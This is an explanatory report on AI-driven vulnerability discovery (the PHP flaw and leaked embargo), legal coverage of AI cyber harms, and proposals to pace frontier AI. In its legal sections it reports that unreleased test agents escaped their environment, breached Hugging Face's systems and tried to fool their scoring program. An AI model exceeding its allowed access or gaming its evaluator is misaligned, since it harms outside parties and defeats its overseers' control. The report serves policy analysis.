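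PHP, a programming language, runs on roughly 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts how a developer noticed signs of a serious flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew how to attack it, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes on many add-ons. The security team, which made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree on a repair, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, the Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

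The security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP on 30 July 2026. Twelve days later it reported a flaw that would let an attacker take over a server without a password. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, did so on 24 August. According to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Wiz's researchers say the attack was at the edge of what people could have worked out alone, and that frontier models made it much easier.

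Calif and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, but the computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan writes that Calif used OpenAI's models. Two teams are more likely to find the same thing if they use similar tools. The security consultant Daniel Card says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a person also contributed, by deciding where Calif's model should look.

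PHP's developers planned to publish the patch, which covered this flaw and a related one, at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. The embargo broke two days before that. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the times:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers start to circulate online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's developers publish an advance notice and move the patch forward by a day |
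| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software security company, releases repaired copies early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's developers publish the patch |

One of the first leaks came from a self-employed consultant who wanted to warn other PHP users. He says his contact told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. His post rated the flaws' severity 10 out of 10, but the actual score was 9.2. Within hours a researcher posted what he claimed were the full details, with two demonstration programs, though iTnews could not confirm that the programs worked (*Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken*, 2026).

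Publishing the patch at once would have left many users with a public flaw and no easy way to repair it, because the companies that package PHP for their customers weren't ready (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). Chainguard's early release had a similar effect, because attackers could study the repair more than six hours before most users could install it. Chainguard's chief executive defends the decision, which he says he made after talking to several other researchers.

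In the meantime, governments told organisations to consider disconnecting systems they could not repair. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice. Japan's finance ministry and the bank Mitsubishi UFJ suspended some services, according to The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*. So the flaws disrupted public services even where nobody attacked them.

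Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement. It counted tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the end of the day. Many of these attempts had little chance of succeeding because Cloudflare had set up filters against the attacks before the flaws became public (Cloudflare, 2026).

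Attackers may have started before the leak. The PHP Foundation's director says nobody reported any exploitation before the patch, but Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) lists an attempt that Amazon's decoy computers recorded on 17 October. Both can be true if the attempt failed or Amazon only noticed it later. If the date is right, though, somebody outside the embargo had either already learned the secret or found the flaw independently.

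### Who could install the patch

Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions its developers no longer support. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) records that the developers made minimal repairs for three of the older versions, 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, for people able to build the software themselves. They made no repairs for version 7.3 or earlier. About 7.7% of PHP sites still use version 5, whose support ended in 2018.

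International Business Times UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* cites a scan that found about 884,000 internet-facing machines running version 8.1 or older. Not all of them were vulnerable, because some distributors patch old versions without changing the version number. This also made it hard for careful administrators to confirm that their machines were safe.

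The security researcher Kevin Beaumont expected "a mass of incidents". Three weeks later, only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, mostly through firewalls whose owners had left the administration pages open to the internet. An attacker has to adapt the attack to each server's build, which is hard to do remotely. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 adds that many of the attack programs in circulation were generated with AI by people who didn't know enough to make them work.

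Some experts therefore told ITPro that the threat had been overblown. They may be right, but the low number of break-ins doesn't prove it, because many likely victims had installed the patch, put up filters or disconnected their servers. An attacker could also have stolen passwords in October and not used them yet.

### A hundred thousand flaws

PHP was only part of the "Black October" wave. Within days, GitLab fixed a flaw that had the maximum severity score of ten and had been present in 12 years of its releases, and Oracle fixed one in Java that it rated 9.1. According to Hindustan Times, browser makers also received an email containing eight private keys, the secret numbers that let websites prove who they are. One of the keys was the number 4, although such keys should be 116 digits long.

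AI probably helped find most of these flaws. But The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) points out that the label covers very different events, some from before October. In one, attackers tampered with a backup program's update servers between April and July.

The yearly totals are better evidence of a real change. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Both counts were roughly double the 2025 total with seven weeks of the year left.

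Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July update, then a record (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). It fixed more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November, up from about 100 a month in 2025. Google released 3,686 security fixes for its Chrome browser between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025 (NDTV, 2026, *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them*).

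AI's contribution is less certain than the totals. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new flaws to AI, but his company counted only 1,061 flaws in the first half of the year whose discoverers openly credited it. Both can be true if most discoverers don't mention their tools, or if AI's share grew sharply over the summer.

### Why flaws are not attacks

A published flaw may be harmless in practice. One of Microsoft's October fixes, for example, was for a flaw in Windows Paint. Other flaws are in programs that few people use, or are too hard to exploit to be worth an attacker's time. But Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that the flaws AI discovers are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely, so the increase isn't limited to harmless flaws.

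Two organisations list the flaws that attackers have used, and their figures differ. CISA confirmed 245 in 2025 and 283 so far in 2026, a rise of about 16%. VulnCheck has added 1,363 to its list this year and says the exploited share has stayed at about 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). If that share held steady while the total number of recorded flaws doubled, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, a much larger rise than in CISA's count.

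Neither list measures the number of attacks. Attackers can use one flaw in millions of attempts, as they did with PHP's, and an intruder with a stolen password can break in without a new flaw. Evidence of a break-in often surfaces months later, so this year's figures will probably rise.

Attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, and it has since fallen further. An organisation that installs patches once a quarter could just about keep ahead of the typical attack in 2025, but it no longer can.

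### What early access achieved

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Patch the Planet try to give defenders a head start. By Anthropic's count, Glasswing's partners, about 50 organisations, found 10,000 serious flaws in the first month.

VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 published flaws up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. This count may leave out real flaws, because partners may publish under their own names and a flaw in a company's private software usually gets no CVE number. But a large backlog of unrepaired flaws would also keep the count low. Repairs can take a lot of labour. Bank of America, for example, brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found.

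Patch the Planet helps maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Its clearest success so far is PHP, which Calif audited as part of the programme. In 12 days, the audit found an attack that people had failed to find in two years. The repair then took 71 days, even though PHP's developers gave it top priority and eventually worked through weekends. Better models would have shortened the search more easily than the repair.

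AI also adds to the maintainers' work. PHP's security team has published 15 flaws since July and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI tools help to sort the reports, but Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads each one and tries to reproduce it before the team reaches a verdict. The maintainer of curl, a free program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed his team.

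Sundararajan worries that an AI developer could profit from selling protection against dangers that its own models have increased. That is a real conflict of interest, though in this case the flaw was decades old and other companies' models could have found it too. Her concern is a better reason to fund maintainers independently than to refuse the companies' help.

### When the repair causes the damage

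The November outages affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and other organisations. The Wall Street Journal suggested that hasty patching was partly responsible. International Business Times Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) reports that Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, told analysts that unintended consequences of patching and configuration changes were partly behind recent outages.

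The idea is plausible because every patch changes a working system. Suppose one patch in a thousand breaks something important. A company that installs 100 a year can expect one serious failure in a decade, but if it has to install 2,000, it can expect two a year. Having less time for testing would also make each patch riskier.

Nobody has yet shown that this is what happened in November. The router installation at the US aviation authority, for example, may have been unrelated to AI-discovered flaws. Arora also sells security products, so he isn't neutral.

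Organisations can reduce both risks by prioritising fewer patches. CISA dropped its fixed repair deadlines in June and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers already use and machines that face the internet. If only about 1.4% of flaws are ever exploited, this saves a great deal of work. However, nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, and the first victims of a newly exploited flaw get no warning.

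### Will the defenders win in the end?

Optimists regard the many flaws now being found as a backlog that developers can clear. Old software contains a limited number of flaws, and each repair removes one for every user who updates. Developers can also use the same models to search new code before they release it, an advantage attackers don't have. Linus Torvalds, who created the operating system Linux, already sees signs that the flood of patches has peaked. Jason Clinton, a security official at Anthropic, wrote in October that things would get much worse before they got better, and that defenders needed to "hold on for ~18 months".

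Anthropic has also used AI for formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. It checked more than 100 open-source libraries and found flaws that years of testing had missed. Sundararajan, who works on such methods, cautions that someone still has to specify correctly what the program should do, and that a proof is reliable only if its assumptions are correct.

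The backlog may not be as limited as the optimists hope. Programmers keep writing new code, and stronger models find flaws that weaker ones missed. PHP's developers scanned their code with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but Calif later showed how to attack PHP. The main US database also added nearly 17,500 new flaws in October, a monthly record and about four times as many as a year earlier. One month can't refute Torvalds, but October's count should have been lower if the peak had come in the summer.

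The next year or so looks dangerous on either view. Axios has reported that the investment firm Bridgewater puts the chance of an economically disruptive attack within a year at one in three. Any such estimate is a judgment, because there have been too few of these attacks to calculate a reliable rate. The estimate also depends on what counts as disruptive, since the PHP flaws interrupted banking and government services in several countries even though hardly any attacks succeeded.

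In the long run, defenders will probably gain the advantage in software that updates itself, such as browsers and recent phones. They are much less likely to gain it on machines that nobody updates. In India, about 41% of web traffic from Windows desktop computers in September came from Windows 10, which now gets security fixes only for users who enrol in an extended update programme. About one in five Android devices browsing the web there runs a version that no longer receives critical system fixes. In the buffer model, users who never get these fixes need unlimited time to prepare, so a few more months' notice won't protect them.

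Industrial equipment is often in the same position. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a box that controls supermarket refrigeration. VulnCheck's decoys recorded the first attempted attack an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US database. The manufacturer has not patched the box since March, so finding more flaws helps owners only if they act on the warnings themselves.

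Saboteurs attacked the refrigerators of about 700 supermarkets, and French investigators found related controllers among the compromised equipment. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Clubic mentions no use of AI in the sabotage. VulnCheck thinks the attacks on its decoys came from opportunists unrelated to the sabotage. A shopkeeper who owns one of these controllers can disconnect it from the public internet in an afternoon, but the only permanent fix is to buy a new one.

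## How far do existing laws cover these dangers?

Existing laws are fairly good at punishing people who use AI to attack others. They do less to constrain the companies that build the models, especially before a model's release.

Three cases are useful for testing whether a rule covers these dangers. A customer may misuse a closed model, as a Chinese state-sponsored group did with Claude in 2025. Someone may download an open-weight model, train it to stop refusing requests, and use it to break into a dental clinic's computer systems. An unreleased model may also do damage while its developer is testing it, as in the Hugging Face breach.

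### Laws that predate AI

In September 2026 President Trump dismissed calls for new rules because, he said, the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). He is right that many older laws apply.

The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It applies even when an AI agent carries out the intrusion, so it covers both the customer and the stranger, though the police may not be able to find them.

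The Hugging Face breach would be hard to prosecute because the statute requires intentional access. A court can't convict an AI agent, so prosecutors would need a person who meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted that, and the company meant its agents to stay where they were. The Morris worm, to which Bruce Schneier compared the breach, was different because Robert Morris deliberately wrote a program to enter other people's computers. When he appealed against his conviction, the court ruled in 1991 that prosecutors had to show only that he meant to get in, not that he meant to do damage.

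Hugging Face could instead sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and causing a loss as a result. It would have a good argument, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and let the tests continue. However, there was no agreed standard of care for such tests, and American courts often refuse compensation in negligence cases for purely financial losses, such as the cost of staff time. The computer-crime statute also lets victims sue, but it excludes claims over negligently designed software.

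The dental clinic has a weaker claim against the developer of the open-weight model. The developer will say that it isn't responsible for a crime by someone who deliberately removed the model's safeguards. A court might disagree if the developer knew how easily people could remove them, but the clinic might then have to collect damages from a company in another country.

Consumer-protection law lets officials investigate before anyone sues. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and on 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The ban works best against a company that breaks a promise to its customers, and it is less clear whether it covers damage to an outside company like Hugging Face.

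California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models, ITWeb reports. He says developers are legally responsible for ensuring that their models don't carry out cyberattacks, including "during model testing and development". This is a prosecutor's position, which a court would have to accept. Bonta has also joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models, so he evidently doesn't think existing laws are enough.

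Export control has so far worked faster than any other older law. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans, and restored it on 1 July. The government can therefore already cut off access to a closed model, though clumsily, but it can't do the same for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

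### Laws for AI developers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest law written for AI. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test models and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

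The Act is most useful when a customer misuses a closed model, because the developer has to anticipate the misuse and can withdraw the model if ordered to. The publisher of a very capable open-weight model has the same duties, but nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Someone who alters a copy has almost no duties under the Act, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat them as the model's new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that.

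The Act is unclear about damage caused during a developer's own tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't yet apply to the unreleased model in the July breach. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act asks developers to assess risks before release as well as after.

An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay makes little difference to the three cases, because those duties concern systems sold for particular sensitive purposes and none of the cases involves such a system.

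In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan that also covers models they use only internally. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, compared with 72 hours under New York's law.

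The Hugging Face breach might not have been reportable in California. As enacted, SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The law also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July agents tried to fool the program that scored them, but they were far from causing a catastrophe, so it is debatable whether this provision would apply.

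Britain has no equivalent law. The government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill on frontier models, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. AISI's tests are useful, but British law doesn't require developers to submit models for them.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China. They exempt AI development that isn't offered to the Chinese public, including a company's internal tests. They also don't cover a copy of GLM-5.3 that a criminal in another country runs on his own computer. China's newest rules, in force since July 2026, have little to do with hacking because they concern chatbots that behave like people.

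### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary agreements. According to Newsday (2026), an executive order of 2 June lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. Three months later the framework for these reviews was still secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

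On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses both, and a committee of the company's board oversees the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies are specifically supposed to ensure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. So the accord addresses the Hugging Face problem more directly than most of the laws above.

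But nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", while National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of checking compliance. It also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they have to test. The FTC might bring a deception case against a company that advertised its audits and then didn't carry them out, so the accord could have some indirect legal force. It has no force over the Chinese developers whose open-weight models ARTEX's users preferred, because those developers didn't sign it.

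### Would the kill switch bill have covered the breach?

Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would create binding federal duties. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the simpler one, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. It would require certain companies to be able to shut down their models and cut off users, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After an incident, the department could order a company to restrict or shut down a model, and fine it up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed.

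The sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach when they announced the bill. But the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

The bill might also not have covered the breach. It defines a reportable incident as something that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, so Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency powers. One could argue the opposite, because the bill says red-teaming takes place in "a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's live servers were not one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say the agents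 were in a structured test the whole time.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models like the one involved in the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, which would leave that model out. A company falls under the bill if it offers others a model that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and if it earned at least $500 million from that model in the previous year. OpenAI probably qualifies through the models behind ChatGPT. The definition of a covered model doesn't mention release, so once a company qualifies, the bill may reach its unreleased models too. Congress could settle both questions with a sentence or two.

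### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the more ambitious bill on the same day. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes duties that grow with the size of the company. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents. Companies with revenue above $50 million that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also need a public safety plan and a yearly audit. If a company spends $10 billion and has revenue above $5 billion, a licensed outside body would have to continuously assess whether its precautions are good enough.

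The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would cover the breach better. It lists loss of control as a critical incident, even if it happens in a test and nobody is hurt, and would give companies 72 hours to report one. Between 4 and 7 July, OpenAI discovered that agents in the same test had taken over one of its internal services. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but if this counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by 10 July at the latest, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems.

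A report alone wouldn't have stopped the tests. The Commerce Secretary could order a company to stop using a model, even internally, but only after finding an imminent risk of harm on the scale of a major incident. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a similar threshold, under which the department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has done that much harm. High thresholds protect companies from arbitrary shutdowns, but they mean officials would have to predict something far worse than anything AI has done so far.

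Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that releases a model's weights may have to reassess the risk of catastrophe. It couldn't defend a model that provides dangerous information by saying a rival's model does too, because the bill exempts only information people can find from a source other than such a model. This is sensible, since otherwise developers could use each open-weight release to justify the next.

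None of these bills does much to stop a stranger who modifies an AI system to commit a crime, such as robbing a clinic. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced systems, and it counts anyone who "substantially modifies" such a system as its developer. That definition may legally cover the stranger, but he won't submit his model for testing before using it in a crime.

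| Rule | Customer misuses a closed model | Stranger alters an open-weight model | Unreleased model does damage in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computer-crime law | Punishes the customer | Punishes the stranger | Probably nobody to convict |
| US negligence law | Developer may be liable | Claim against the developer is weak | Good claim, but financial losses may not count |
| EU AI Act | Developer must reduce the risk | Publisher of a very capable model must reduce the risk | Unclear, because testing before release is exempt |
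| California's SB 53 | Large developers must follow a safety plan | Same, but the stranger has no such duty | Plan must cover internal use; incident may not be reportable |
| China's 2023 rules | Cover services for the Chinese public | Don't reach a private copy abroad | Don't apply |
| White House accord | Voluntary checks | No hold on developers who didn't sign | Voluntary checks |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Developer must be able to cut off the customer | Developer can't switch off downloaded copies | Possibly excluded |
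| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Plans, audits and incident reports | Duties for the publisher, hardly any hold on the stranger | Covers internal use and loss of control |

Existing law is weakest in the middle column, where the only strong entry is punishment after the fact. That punishment depends on catching someone who leaves no record with a developer. Better-drafted laws can't do much about this once people have the model.

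### What Congress may do

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress on 3 January. Passage seems unlikely. An Associated Press report that WPXI carried in early December found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes restrictions on exporting AI chips as a more likely result of the session.

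The new Congress will be more favourable to regulation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Some Republicans have sponsored AI safety bills, but defying a president of their own party is a bigger step.

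The parties also disagree about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it regulates, and Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. She has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules and adding audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not endorsed her changes.

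The administration has been trying to weaken state laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In Utah, the White House sent a letter calling a Republican's frontier AI bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If the federal government blocks state laws before passing its own, American developers will have fewer binding duties than they do now.

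Even a law passed quickly would take effect slowly. If Trump signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 January 2027, the rules for licensing outside assessors would be due around the end of June. The largest developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire an assessor. That would put their deadline in mid-2028, about 18 months after signing, which matches the delay assumed in the earlier calculation of how far AI advances before a law takes effect.

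### The case against new rules

The most common objection is competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI companies can regulate themselves, and that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". This is a serious argument against halting American development, but neither House bill would halt it except in an emergency. Audits and incident reports cost little for a company that spends billions on AI.

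Delaying releases would hurt developers more. Closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. A month-long government review, the longest that Trump's June order provides for, would use up about a quarter of that lead. But the developer could keep working on its next model during the review, so it would lose sales rather than research time.

Industry groups also object to the expense. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general,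 most of which have nothing to do with frontier models.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a better argument from CCIA's head, Matt Schruers. He says that state laws can contradict one another, for example by requiring proof of a user's age while restricting the personal data that would prove it, and that small companies are least able to cope. This is a good reason to want consistent rules but a poor reason to oppose the FRONTIER Act, which would hardly affect small companies.

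The best objection is that it is too early to know what to require. There is no agreed method for testing whether an agent will stay within its limits, and a law that prescribes today's methods could force companies to run useless tests. The FRONTIER Act deals with this fairly well by letting outside assessors propose their own methods and revoking an assessor's licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete.

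The bill deals less well with improvements in training efficiency. It lets officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. In three years, a developer could use an eighth of the computing to match a model that barely meets the threshold today, and would not have to report anything.

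## What could narrow the gap?

There are four ways to narrow the gap between capability and governance: slowing the arrival of dangerous abilities at the frontier, delaying their spread, getting defences ready sooner, and limiting the damage when defences fail. In the buffer model, delaying the spread lengthens the buffer, and faster defence shortens the time defenders need. Slowing the frontier helps only if people use the extra time. Limiting the damage helps even organisations that weren't ready for an attack.

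### Slowing the frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. The signatories worry mainly about automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors, because it could make progress too fast for people to control. They write that no company or country wants to slow down alone, because each is under intense competitive pressure.

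Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the statement asks for preparation, not for a slower pace now. This allowed people who disagree about a lot to sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

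Dario Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that contains his botnet forecast. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
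3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or attack computers, so researchers could have learned little about those problems from studying the models. They can learn a lot from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. That is a reasonable answer to people who say a slowdown merely postpones the problem, although nobody knows whether two years would be enough.

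Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI developers took nine hours to endorse a slower pace. But an endorsement doesn't commit them to slowing down, and competition can undo such promises, as Anthropic's history shows. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

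Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't slow AI development.

### What the companies have done since October

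Anthropic has carried out the first step. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access since mid-October. On 30 November, Amodei described further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It wants to use the time to improve the model's security and alignment. Punto Informatico also reports that Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, though the number doesn't show how serious they are. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

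Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. But it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, so customers have hardly had to wait for new models yet.

OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused again in September. It then dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). This is probably the clearest case so far of a company withholding a finished product for safety reasons.

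It is unclear whether the September pause is over, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. AISI published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so OpenAI evidently had a newer model ready by then. Google seems not to have slowed down at all. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

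Big Technology concludes that the frontier "remains largely unpaced" apart from some short delays. That is a fair description of the speed of development, but the companies have done more to allow outside scrutiny, which is a smaller sacrifice for them than slowing down.

### Two proposed limits

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on future models, though it exempts safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The delay is meant to prevent a runaway process in which each model quickly builds a better one.

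Suppose each generation of models is needed to build the next, which takes c days, and the company then waits w days. The number of generations per year is

365 ÷ (c + w)

The building times in this table are invented:

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 per year | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 per year | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73 per year | 19.2 | 3.8 |

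A 14-day wait makes little difference while a new generation of models takes months to build. It would matter much more if AI systems made the work very fast. With a 90-day wait, a company couldn't produce more than about four generations a year, however good its automated researchers were. But the rule works only if lawmakers define "new model" well. Otherwise a company could keep improving an old model in small steps and never trigger the wait.

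On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different limit. Developers would agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. A week later Altman and Brockman endorsed a similar idea in an essay, which Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises. They suggest defining the level partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text.

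Exame reports a loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity is e raised to the loss, or about 2.7 and 2.5. GPT-4's predictions were therefore about as uncertain, on average, as a choice between two and a half equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.7, a perplexity of 2, but doesn't know what they will be.

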